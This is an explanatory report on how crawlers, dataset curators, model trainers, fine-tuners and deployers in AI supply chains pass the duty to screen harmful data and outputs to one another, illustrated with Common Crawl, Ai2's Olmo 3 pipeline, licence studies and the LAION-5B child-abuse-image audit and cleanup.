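# Buck-passing between upstream and downstream parties in AI supply chains

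## The parties in an AI supply chain and what screening means

An AI supply chain is the group of organisations whose data, models and software go into an AI product. A company that offers a chatbot has rarely made all of it. It often rents or downloads a model from another firm, which trained the model on text that a third organisation copied from the web and a fourth sorted. Much of the web is spam, pornography, private information or other harmful material, so someone has to remove it or at least stop the product from repeating it. Screening means checking data, a model or the model's outputs for harmful, illegal or defective material, and removing or blocking what turns up. Every party in the chain could do some screening. Buck-passing is when a party treats it as someone else's duty, by saying so, by writing it into a contract or by designing a product on that assumption.

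*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines an organisation as upstream of another if it supplies inputs that the other needs for its AI work. The organisation that receives the inputs is downstream. The same firm can be downstream of its suppliers and upstream of its customers.

### One web page, from crawl to answer

Suppose a travel site publishes a page about Seattle that mentions the Space Needle and the 1962 World's Fair. Parties in five roles handle the page before a chatbot repeats that information.

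A crawler copies web pages in bulk and stores them. The best known is Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives its archive away and by policy leaves most filtering to whoever downloads it. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), it collected 2.14 billion pages in two weeks that month, from 40.2 million hosts. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing training data, describes the three main forms of Common Crawl's files: the raw page as the web server sent it, the plain text, and structured data about the page.

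A curator selects and filters the copies. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit, has documented this work in unusual detail. Its curation for the Olmo 3 language models began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, according to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The Seattle page stays in if its address is not on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, its text is not very short, very long or too repetitive, and it contains English. These and similar rules left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, so if ten travel sites carried nearly the same text, only the most recently crawled copy survived. Ai2 then sorted the pages by topic and estimated quality and drew its training mix from them, using about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of those it started with. Almost all of this filtering serves quality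 and efficiency. A unique, well-written page of harmful English would probably pass unless its address was on the blocklist.

Ai2 distributes text, while LAION, a German non-profit that curates image datasets, distributes only links and captions, so anyone who wants to train on the images has to download them.

A trainer runs the data through an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. Ai2 trained its larger Olmo 3 model for about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips. The result is a file of weights that the Seattle page has influenced, but nobody can delete the page's paragraph about the Space Needle from it. The trainer can publish the weights for download, or keep them and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model over the internet and receive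 answers.

A fine-tuner trains an existing model further for its own purpose. Ai2 did this itself when it spent about nine days turning the larger Olmo 3 model into a version that reasons step by step, and it then trained a version for ordinary chat. Because the weights are public, anyone else can do the same with other data and share the altered weights.

A deployer puts the product in front of users. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) calls a model alone "an inert artifact", and the deployer builds the chat window and the software around it. On Ai2's own chat site, an earlier Olmo model wrote that "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that found the same words in the training data and gave the address of a page containing them. The tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces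 of words) in under five seconds. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the page caused the answer. The search also requires the complete training data, which a deployer renting someone else's model will rarely have.

Later stages of the chain also feed back into earlier ones. Lee and colleagues point out that developers rate a model's answers and use the ratings to adjust it. Ai2 trained its quality filter for web pages partly on real conversations between people and chatbots.

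### Who fills the roles, and how chains branch

Ai2 filled every role for Olmo 3, though it relied on Common Crawl for web pages. Its own crawler gathered 238 million PDF documents. Other chains split the roles among several parties. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, Brown (2023) distinguishes systems that a firm builds in-house, systems that rely on another firm's API, and systems that a developer builds or fine-tunes for a customer. He warns that a small company selling directly to the public may lack the power or access to fix the risks in what it sells. Some chains are longer. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, according to the relationships that Cen and colleagues collected.

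Many AI models can be built from a single one. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main public site for sharing models, counts more than 2 million models on it. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) started with 3,859 applications on the site and traced both the models that theirs were built from and the models built from theirs. Of the 109,211 models they reached, 90 percent descended from 161. This method favours models with many relatives, so the share for the whole site may be lower. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen models have more than 300,000 derivatives. A Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research counts 151,448 on Hugging Face's own site.

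Documentation gets thinner further down the supply chain. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models and found that a third had no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its risks. Cards also tended to get shorter from a parent model to its descendants. Datasets are even harder to trace. Ma and colleagues found only 308 applications that directly named their datasets.

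Models also influence one another through data. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) traced the declared ancestry of four well-documented releases, including Olmo 3. Between 75 and 82 percent of the dependencies led to outside organisations, and some chains were eight links long. For example, SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, was trained partly on mathematical web pages selected by a classifier, which had been trained on ratings from Meta's Llama 3. Llama 3 therefore influenced which pages SmolLM3 was trained on, although SmolLM3's model card does not mention Llama. The developers themselves had not known about some of the links the study found. The study counted only dependencies that developers had disclosed somewhere, so the real number is probably higher.

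The November 2026 study by Cen and colleagues maps ties between organisations much more widely. They began with 36 model providers and searched the web month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026, for reports of partnerships and deals. A language model then extracted who supplies, funds or owns whom from more than 13,000 documents. In a hand check of 50 extracted relationships, 45 were right on every point, one was wrong on a detail, and the sources for four had become unavailable. After filtering, the map contains 4,520 actors and 37,472 ties.

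Dependence reaches well beyond direct customers. Hugging Face has 140 direct supply ties in the data, but 942 actors lie within two steps downstream of it. The figures are 311 and 852 for OpenAI, and 426 and 1,019 for Google. Cen and colleagues measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, HHI = Σ*s*², where *s* is each company's share of all ties. The index's reciprocal, 1/HHI, is the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same score.

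| Ties between companies | Companies | Share held by the top 10% | 1/HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

The 1,204 companies with model ties are thus about as concentrated as 28 companies with equal shares would be. It is less clear whether concentration is increasing. The share of the top tenth has risen since the end of 2023, but so has 1/HHI, which on its own would suggest a more even spread.

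These figures count reported ties, not money or use, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. Coverage is also densest around the 36 providers they started from, which don't include Common Crawl or LAION. Trainers can download free archives without signing a deal that a newspaper might report. The data row therefore probably understates how much depends on a few free sources. Common Crawl pages made up 76 percent of the tokens in Ai2's mix.

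Concentration matters for screening because the protection from an upstream check, like the effect of a miss, extends to every product built on the model. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, found that base-model providers' design choices carry through to products that others build by fine-tuning those models.

### What there is to screen for

Each party holds something different, so screening takes a different form at each stage.

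| Party | Hands on | Screening at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler | Files of copied pages | Skipping or deleting addresses known for illegal or unwanted material |
| Curator | Text files, or lists of links | Filtering by address, by wording or by a classifier's score; comparing images with lists of known illegal ones |
| Trainer | Weights, or access over the internet | Filtering the data again; testing the model's answers; training it to refuse some requests |
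| Fine-tuner | Altered weights, or access to them | Checking the data it adds; testing whether the further training weakened the refusals |
| Deployer | Answers to users | Blocking some requests and answers; watching how people use the product; fixing the surrounding software |

Some harms enter with the training data. In 2023 researchers found links to images of child sexual abuse in a LAION dataset, and those images were illegal whether or not anyone trained a model on them. Personal information is less clear-cut. When Ai2 screened its PDFs for it, the team noticed that a conference paper and a bank statement can contain the same name and employer, but only the bank statement is a problem. The team therefore asked whether people normally write that type of document for the public. It used two of Google's Gemma models to sort the documents, and the resulting rules removed 4.9 percent of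 the PDFs. Ettinger and colleagues list no comparable step in their main account of the web pages.

Other harms first appear in training. A model can invent a court case even if every legal text in its data was accurate, because it learns to produce likely wording and has no list of real cases to check against. The data has no faulty page for a curator to find, so someone has to test the model itself.

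A third group arises only in a particular use. Ma and colleagues describe a new user of HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chatbot, who opened a first conversation and found four other people's chat histories in the account. The model didn't cause this; either the software had exposed the histories or someone had failed to clear out test data. Brown gives the example of a lung-cancer diagnosis tool that transcribes doctors' comments using speech recognition bought from another company. A misheard word that would be a nuisance in a note-taking app could matter a great deal there, and the speech company may never learn where its model is used.

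Nobody has good figures on which group is largest. Ma and colleagues confirmed 18 reported problems with datasets, 325 with models and 50 with applications, but they worked mainly from complaints on public forums, and few users ever open a dataset. Many harms also result from more than one failure. For example, a bank statement in the training data harms its owner when a curator misses it, the model memorises it and the deployer's filter lets it through to a stranger, and any of the parties could have prevented this.

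### Six terms from economics and law

A tenant's worn washing-machine hose illustrates the terms for such situations. Replacing it would cost the tenant £20. Leaving it in place would carry a one-in-a-hundred chance of a flood that does £5,000 of damage to the flat below, an expected loss of £50.

That £50 is an *external cost*, meaning it falls on someone other than the person whose choice creates it. A tenant who never has to pay for floods saves £20 by doing nothing, although the two households together would be £30 better off with a new hose.

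The *cheapest cost avoider* is the party able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The downstairs neighbour could waterproof the ceiling for £2,000 and the landlord could send a plumber for £80, but the tenant is the cheapest cost avoider because they could prevent the harm for less than either.

Under *negligence*, the tenant pays for the damage only if they took too little care. Skipping a £20 precaution against an expected loss of £50 would normally count as too little care. If the tenant had fitted a new hose last month and it burst anyway, the neighbour would bear the loss. Under *strict liability*, the tenant pays in both cases.

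Suppose the landlord is also at fault because they ignored a report that the stop valve was jammed. *Joint and several liability* allows the neighbour to claim the whole £5,000 from either of them, and the neighbour will sensibly pick the one with money. A landlord who has paid may then have *recourse*, a right to recover the tenant's share from the tenant, but that right is worth little if the tenant has no money.

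The hose is an easy case because everyone knows whose it is. In an AI supply chain, the curator may assume that the trainer will filter the data again, the trainer may assume that the curator already has, and the deployer may assume that both did their part. These assumptions are reasonable, since some curators and trainers do screen, as Ai2 did. But if every party relies on another to screen, the data might not be screened at all.

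## How each party passes on the duty to screen

Few parties hide that they leave screening to someone else. They say so in interviews, in the licence that comes with a file, or in the terms a customer accepts.

### The crawler

Common Crawl has been the most open about passing on the duty to screen. Baack (2024) interviewed its director and main crawl engineer in mid-2023 for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. The director opposed removing pages to change how a language model behaves, and thought this work belonged "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". A researcher who wants to measure how common hate speech is in a country needs the archive to include it. Common Crawl therefore leaves the sorting "up to the downstream user".

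Common Crawl makes an exception for spam. Some domains consist of junk pages that link to one another, and a crawler that strays into them can get stuck until they make up most of the crawl. Staff watch for this and intervene manually. The director also defended stopping at about three billion pages, because a crawl ten times as large would contain more junk for users to filter out. So Common Crawl does screen when bad pages would spoil the crawl itself, but not for hate speech, which does its harm later in other parties' products.

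Common Crawl's terms of use put the policy into legal form by requiring users to "indemnify, defend and hold harmless" the organisation and its staff, which means paying their costs if someone makes a claim against them. *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026), from the News Media Alliance, a trade body for American publishers, quotes the terms as covering AI training on the pages, anything the resulting systems generate, copyright infringement, and "any actions taken by end-users of AI Systems". Anyone who trains a chatbot on the archive therefore agrees to cover Common Crawl for claims over what the chatbot's users do.

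Common Crawl's terms also forbid users from mining the data for personally identifiable information, according to Tom Morris's (2022) reply in the mailing list thread *Datasheet, copyright, or privacy information for Common Crawl?*. Morris advised anyone training at scale to consult their own lawyers. A trainer who wants to keep personal information out of a model has to find it first, so the ban leaves the screening to the trainer.

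Baack suggested that Common Crawl could at least require users to credit it, so that outsiders could see which models used its pages. Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he had read the report and would not adopt the idea. "It's not our job," he said, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. "We're just a bunch of dusty bookshelves." But Common Crawl does more than store web pages. PPC Land also reports that its developers have co-written papers on curating training data and that it hosts several AI training datasets, including one for the chipmaker Nvidia.

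### The dispute with publishers

Publishers' dispute with Common Crawl is about copyright, not harmful content, but it shows what happens when outsiders ask an upstream party to remove something. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* recounts a November 2025 report by The Atlantic's Alex Reisner that the archive held millions of paywalled news articles. Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*, replied that the crawler does not go behind paywalls or log in to websites. Both accounts can be true because some news sites send the whole article to every visitor and rely on a browser script to hide it from non-subscribers, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run such scripts.

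The disagreement about deletion is harder to resolve. The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and Reisner still found many of them in 2025. The Danish Rights Alliance made a similar request in July 2024. That December, Common Crawl's lawyer told the alliance that about 50 percent of the material had been removed, and other publishers were told 50, then 70, then 80 percent. Yet according to the storage logs, no content file had changed since 2016.

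Skrenta says the archive uses a file format that nobody can edit without breaking the files' integrity. Common Crawl instead leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its search tools. Anyone who downloads an older crawl still gets the articles, so it is unclear what the percentages measured, and Skrenta did not answer Reisner's question about where they came from. Common Crawl could publish replacement files instead of editing the old ones, though that would be slow work for a small team with many petabytes of data. As the News Media Alliance points out, Common Crawl's own terms give it the right to remove any content at any time, but it has not accepted a duty to do so.

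In its April 2026 letter the Alliance complained that some members had been waiting more than two and a half years. Common Crawl keeps a public registry of publishers who have opted out, but according to the Alliance it has no instruction to downloaders not to use those publishers' older pages. In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Its lawyers argued that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime" and that some of Common Crawl's assurances might amount to misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

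Some of the firms that would gain from cleaner data already give Common Crawl money. The Alliance calculated that more than 60 percent of the funds donated to Common Crawl in 2024 came from organisations close to leading AI companies or data brokers. Skrenta had described AI companies' donations as a small fraction of what the archive needs. Both may be true, since the Alliance compared donations with total donations and Skrenta compared them with the archive's needs. Skrenta had also said that no donor controls what Common Crawl collects or removes.

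### Curators

LAION has passed on the duty in two ways. It describes its image datasets as indexes to the internet, which leaves whoever downloads them to check the pictures. When it released its largest dataset, LAION-5B, in 2022, it also recommended the dataset for research and advised against building finished industrial products on it. The advice had little force, because LAION published the links and captions under a licence that allows commercial use. Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion, trained on parts of LAION-5B, came out the same year.

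Curators of text do more filtering, but they usually do it once. Baack found that many trainers reuse the same few filtered versions of Common Crawl, such as Google's C4 and the research group EleutherAI's Pile-CC. For C4, Google removed any page with a word from a crowdsourced list of obscenities. EleutherAI trained a classifier to prefer pages that resembled ones Reddit users had upvoted, and set the cut-off to produce a dataset of the size it needed. In Baack's account, these curators were mainly preparing to train their own models, so they had little time for filtering and did not update the datasets when critics found faults.

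BigScience, a research collaboration that built an open multilingual model, included a filtered version of Common Crawl in its training data because leaving it out might have spoiled comparisons with earlier models. A trainer that reuses filtered data for this reason relies on a filter that nobody maintains any more.

### Trainers

A trainer that publishes a model's weights loses control of them, so it relies on the licence to restrict what others do. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes Meta's Llama licence as allowing commercial use subject to an acceptable-use policy, which lists what users must not do with the model. The 2023 Llama 2 licence also made licensees responsible for deciding whether the model suited their purpose, and required them to indemnify Meta against claims arising from their use of it. Meta published a responsible-use guide with the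 model, which advised developers to filter both what users type and what the model answers.

Google went further in the terms for its Gemma models, which asked each party in the chain to bind the next one. Laufer and colleagues quote a clause that required anyone passing on Gemma, or a model made from it, to give every recipient a copy of the agreement, which listed banned uses, including sexually explicit content.

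OpenAI could rely less on licences because it sold access to its main models and kept the weights, which let it watch for misuse and cut off customers. But its business terms of November 2023 made customers solely responsible for how they used the model's answers and for judging whether those answers were accurate and suitable. Although the three companies kept different amounts of control over their models, all left deployers to decide whether a model was fit for a particular product.

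Such licences have become more common. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) found OpenRAIL licences, an early family with limits on use, in 0.54 percent of Hugging Face's model repositories in September 2022. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that by April 2025 a broader class of machine-learning licences, many with such limits, covered 114,797 models, about 7 percent of those on the site.

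These restrictions can work far down the chain if someone enforces them. Gorwa and Veale describe a fine-tuned model of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, took it down because its staff judged that the model served political purposes, which a custom licence on one of its components did not allow.

### Deployers

The deployer can pass the duty only to the user. OpenAI, which deploys its own models in ChatGPT, told users in its December 2024 consumer terms to check answers for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before relying on or sharing them. It also reminds users under the chat box that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

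This division of labour predates chatbots. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports interviews with developers who wanted to prevent harm but left the main responsibility to users. One developer, who worked on healthcare AI, felt directly responsible for some users' well-being. The others mostly thought of responsibility as meeting a customer's expectations or following the law.

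Checking for a risk that arose in training is much harder for a user than checking a train time or a quotation, because the user usually doesn't know about the risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), which deals with businesses that use AI in regulated work, gives three reasons for this. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. And some risks appear only when one supplier's technology is combined with another's, so no supplier could have warned of them.

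### What a contract can move

Parties pass on the duty to screen mainly through three kinds of contract clause. A *warranty disclaimer* withdraws promises (*warranties*) about what the customer is getting, often with the words "as is". A *liability cap* limits what the supplier will pay the customer if something goes wrong. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's loss.

Under its *Terms of Service*, Crawl4AI provides its web-crawling service "as is" and does not promise "that accessing any given site is lawful for your purpose". It caps its liability at $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. The customer must also cover claims that arise from unlawful use.

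Suppose a small company pays $600 a year on terms like these. It trains a chatbot on the pages it collects, and the chatbot gives out a stranger's medical letter. The stranger sues the company, and a court awards $500,000. The company can recover at most $600 from the crawling service, and perhaps nothing because of the disclaimer. If the stranger instead sues the crawling service and wins the same amount, the service pays it and then claims the money from the company under the indemnity. If the company has only $50,000, the service loses the other $450,000.

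Liability caps and disclaimers in the contracts between an AI supplier and its customer do not limit what an injured third party can claim, because the third party did not sign those contracts. The clauses only settle how the two companies divide the loss. They still affect the third party indirectly, because a supplier that expects its customers to pay has less reason to prevent the harm. Courts and statutes also limit the effect of such clauses between the companies that signed them.

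The clauses a party gets depend on its bargaining power. Nobody negotiates over a free download, so a student and a large technology company accept Common Crawl's indemnity on the same terms. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, note that a few well-resourced organisations dominate the most advanced models, and that switching a product from one provider's model to another's can be expensive. A small deployer that depends on one of these models has little choice but to accept the provider's terms. Hopkins and colleagues add that large business customers can have real influence on their suppliers.

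In 2023 some of those customers got an indemnity from their supplier instead of giving one. Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot products if someone sued them over copyright in the output, and OpenAI made a similar promise to business users. Microsoft's promise applied only if the customer had used the product's built-in filters. An indemnity can therefore give customers a reason to screen if the supplier makes screening a condition. These promises covered only copyright, so they didn't help people whom a chatbot had defamed or given dangerous advice.

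### What gets lost on the way

Passing on a duty does no harm if the next party knows about it and carries it out. Two studies suggest that this often does not happen.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and universities. Under responsible AI guidelines, engineers are supposed to consider how their systems might cause harm, and Widder and Nafus wanted to know how that works when an engineer builds one module of a product that many people help make. The participants often felt that the questions in such guidelines were not theirs to answer, or that they lacked the power to act on them. They left some of the work to low-status staff and thought some of it was a job for the previous or next person in the chain.

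That last belief is the most troubling for screening. If engineers passed the duty only downstream, it would at least end up with the deployer, but some also pass it upstream. Interviews with 27 people can't show how common this is, and the study predates ChatGPT and the rush of products that followed. The interviews also covered what engineers thought about their duties, not whether anyone checked the data.

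The second study, by Jewitt and colleagues, is much larger and examines licences. They collected the licences of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models from Hugging Face, up to April 2025. Then they searched Python code on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, for the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. They analysed the code to check that each program called the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 software projects that used 6,999 models. They compared the licences at each step and counted a conflict when the later licence contradicted or dropped an obligation in the earlier one.

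| Step | Links compared | Conflicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 13,921 | 17.5% |
| Model to software project | 362,424 | 128,568 | 35.5% |
| Dataset to software project | 204,307 | 50,977 | 25.0% |

Most of the loss happens at the second step. Machine-learning licences often limit how people may use a model, but only 0.4 percent of the projects built on models with such licences kept one. Nearly all the others had a permissive licence, which lets people do almost anything with the software as long as they credit its author. This switch accounted for 84.9 percent of the conflicts at that step. Projects kept licences that forbid commercial use in 6.7 percent of cases. Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tuned models on Hugging Face itself also often had laxer licences than the models they came from.

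The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on how one defines a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues also applied the compatibility rules that the European Commission uses for ordinary software licences, the share fell to 3.2 percent. They attribute the gap to those rules not covering machine-learning licences, in particular the duty to pass on the original terms. But how often that duty applies is debatable, because many of the projects probably contain only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face. A developer who never hands over the model may have no duty to hand over its licence. People who run the program can still read the licence on Hugging Face, but they may not think to look.

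The study by Jewitt and colleagues shows that a project's own licence is a poor way to tell the next developer about limits on the model. They suggest that developers choose permissive licences out of convenience, habit and limited knowledge of licensing, and their tool found a compatible alternative for 86.4 percent of the licence conflicts at the second step. The study doesn't show that these projects screen less, because whether a developer copies the licence doesn't determine whether they block harmful answers.

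### The case for passing the duty on

Not every party should screen for everything. Common Crawl, a non-profit, had one employee when OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, and an organization that small can hardly judge billions of pages in many languages for every possible purpose. If it tried, everyone downstream would inherit its mistakes. This happened with the C4 dataset, whose list of obscene words also removed innocuous pages by and for LGBTQ people. A deployer that makes the same mistake in its own filter harms only its own product.

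Deployers also know things that nobody upstream can know, such as who will use the product. A frank description of drug doses may be useful in software for hospital pharmacists but dangerous in a homework app for children, and a curator deciding whether to keep the page doesn't know which product it will end up in. Brown accordingly recommends giving distinct duties to the appropriate actor in each chain, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Under both proposals, a party could pass on some duties but would have to keep others.

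The director's example of the hate-speech researcher is a good argument against deleting pages but a much weaker one against labelling them. Common Crawl could label pages that a classifier flags as hateful and leave them in the archive, so that the researcher could find them more easily and trainers could skip them. Baack criticises Common Crawl for wanting problematic pages in its data without taking responsibility for annotating them. Labels would cost money and would sometimes be wrong, but a trainer could ignore a wrong label, whereas it can't restore a deleted page. The researcher example also doesn't justify keeping child sexual abuse material, which almost no downstream user may lawfully possess.

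Specialisation would better justify passing on the duty to screen if specialists did the screening. The popular filtered versions of Common Crawl came from groups whose real aim was to train models, so Baack proposed dedicated intermediaries that would filter it continuously and publish their methods. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists gaps between organisations in a supply chain among the conditions under which nobody can be held accountable for an AI system. Hopkins and colleagues are more hopeful, since people built these chains and could design them differently.

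Relying on the deployer's knowledge of context also has a practical problem. A deployer knows whether its users are pharmacists or children, but it often cannot find out what data the model it uses was trained on. Baack notes that leading AI companies increasingly keep their training data secret for competitive reasons.

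## What each party is able to screen for

Leaving a harm to the next party makes sense only if that party can find it with reasonable effort. LAION-5B is the best-documented test case, because LAION published the data and outsiders could check what its filters had missed.

### How LAION filtered its links

LAION collected image addresses and alt text from the pages in Common Crawl's archive. Alt text is the description that a website attaches to a picture for people who cannot see it. LAION used a machine-learning model to compare each description with its picture and dropped pairs that clearly did not match. It published the remaining 5.85 billion links and captions with a few estimates about each picture, including the probability that it was unsafe for work.

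LAION knew that links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) might get into its dataset, and it tried to remove them. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, explained that an image model predicted what each picture showed and LAION compared the prediction with a list of unwanted words. Some of the words worked badly because they were legal terms, which people who post such pictures avoid and image models have not learned to recognise.

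LAION's lead engineer told a researcher that the group had tried to remove links to child sexual abuse images but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported that developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April 2023.

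### The Stanford audit

Thiel's team started work in September 2023, after an outsider had reported problem images in the dataset and could not get anyone to act. The law forbids people to go looking for such material, so the researchers worked with hashes instead of opening the pictures. A hash is a short code, computed from a file, that can be used to identify it. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of images they have already identified as illegal. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service fetches a picture from its address, computes its hash and checks it against known cases, so the researchers never had to download or see the picture.

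PhotoDNA found nothing in the outsider's sample. The team then submitted the pictures that LAION's estimates ranked as most likely to be unsafe, and got matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which may lawfully look at such material, removed the errors. Next the team used the numerical descriptions of pictures that LAION had included in the dataset to find others with similar content. That produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.

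Hash lists contain only images that someone has already reported. To look for unreported ones, the team ran a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, and sent its top results to C3P. Finally, it compared the exact hashes in LAION's files with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. By default, PhotoDNA accepted about five queries a second. Checking all 5.85 billion links at that speed would have taken about 37 years, so the team had to choose which links to check.

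Thiel (2023) published the results on 20 December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The team had found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The other 2,218 may include both errors and illegal images that nobody could check. About 30 percent of the links the team tried were already dead, so trainers who downloaded the images in 2022 probably received some that had vanished before the audit. Thiel's gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

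### What the parties said and what they could have done

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December, the day before the report came out. In its statement, LAION (2023) pointed out that it offered only links, "with no images", and said that it had applied "rigorous filters" before publishing. It was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that tracks illegal images online. Others replied to O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*:

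- Common Crawl's Rich Skrenta, in keeping with its policy of leaving filtering to users, said it was "incumbent on" LAION to scan what it took.
- Stability AI, which had helped shape the dataset, said it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion. It said it had not released the older version that was popular for making explicit pictures.
- Google had built its image generator Imagen on a LAION dataset, but decided in 2022 not to make it public after an audit turned up pornography and racist slurs.
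- OpenAI said it did not use LAION's data.

Skrenta had a point about the limits of a crawler. Common Crawl archives web pages, and LAION and its users fetched the pictures separately, so Common Crawl could have done little more than check addresses against a list. Blocking whole sites would not have solved the problem either. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the known images came partly from mainstream social media, and a crawler that skipped those sites would miss a large part of the web.

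LAION was much better placed to screen its data. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out every known illegal image while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation.

Trainers could also have done much of the screening without a hash list. The dataset included an unsafe probability for every link, and LAION later found that it was above 0.99 for nearly all the matches. The first Stable Diffusion models were nevertheless trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset, including pictures with high unsafe scores. A trainer could also audit the dataset itself and stop using it, as Google did, although Google did not repair the dataset for everyone else.

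### Cleaning the dataset

Eight months later, on 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. The IWF and C3P had supplied 16.2 million hashes. LAION compared them with hashes of its own pictures, so nobody there had to open a suspect link. It had computed its hashes in early 2023 to stop people from slipping altered images into the dataset. C3P's list matched 1,129 entries, the IWF's 18 and a list from Thiel 1,714. LAION counted 2,236 matching links, or about one in 2.6 million. The total is less than the sum of the three lists' matches, presumably because the lists overlapped.

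Publishing the cleaned dataset alone would have let anyone find the removed links by comparing it with the old version, and Thiel had worried that a record of changes would become a guide to the illegal material. LAION solved this by removing tens of millions of other links at the same time. For the main version, it dropped entries that had both an unsafe probability above 0.95 and suspicious words in the text, which removed 65 million links, or 1.1 percent. A stricter version lowered the threshold to 0.45 and removed 176 million, or 3 percent.

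LAION called 2,236 an upper bound and said the figure refuted claims of many thousands of links. But the figure bounds only the images that LAION's partners already knew about and that still matched exactly. Changing a single pixel changes a file's exact hash. LAION concluded that current filters "alone are not reliable enough" and advised other curators to get hash lists from expert organisations.

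Not every curator can get all the hash lists. In the Hugging Face discussion *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, mattmdjaga asked whether LAION had filtered one of its other datasets. A LAION member replied that he did not believe the group had access to all of NCMEC's hashes.

LAION also complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg reporter one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have let LAION take the links down sooner.

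Thiel praised the new version and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". The day before the re-release, the company Runway had removed the older Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that a Berkeley researcher had recently asked Runway why it was still public. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of code that nobody maintained. By then people had built thousands of models from that version, by Thiel's estimate, and many had copies on their own computers. A trainer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, even if the curator deletes a link from its next release.

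### Personal information in CommonPool

CommonPool, published in 2023 under the name DataComp, also consists of links from Common Crawl, with 12.8 billion in total. Its curators filtered out pictures and text that their classifiers rated as unsafe, and their download tool blurs faces unless the user switches that off. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1 percent of the dataset, or 12.8 million entries, to see what personal information remained. They found credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates.

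They counted résumés most carefully. A keyword search turned up 3,770 candidates, 3,634 of which could still be downloaded. Discarding illegible and fake ones left 805. They then searched for each person online and found 168 for whom at least three details matched, such as job title or graduation year. Scaled up to the whole dataset, with an allowance for sampling error, that gives 136,000 to 200,000 résumés of people whom a stranger could find online. The true number is probably higher, since a keyword search misses some résumés and some people have no public profile.

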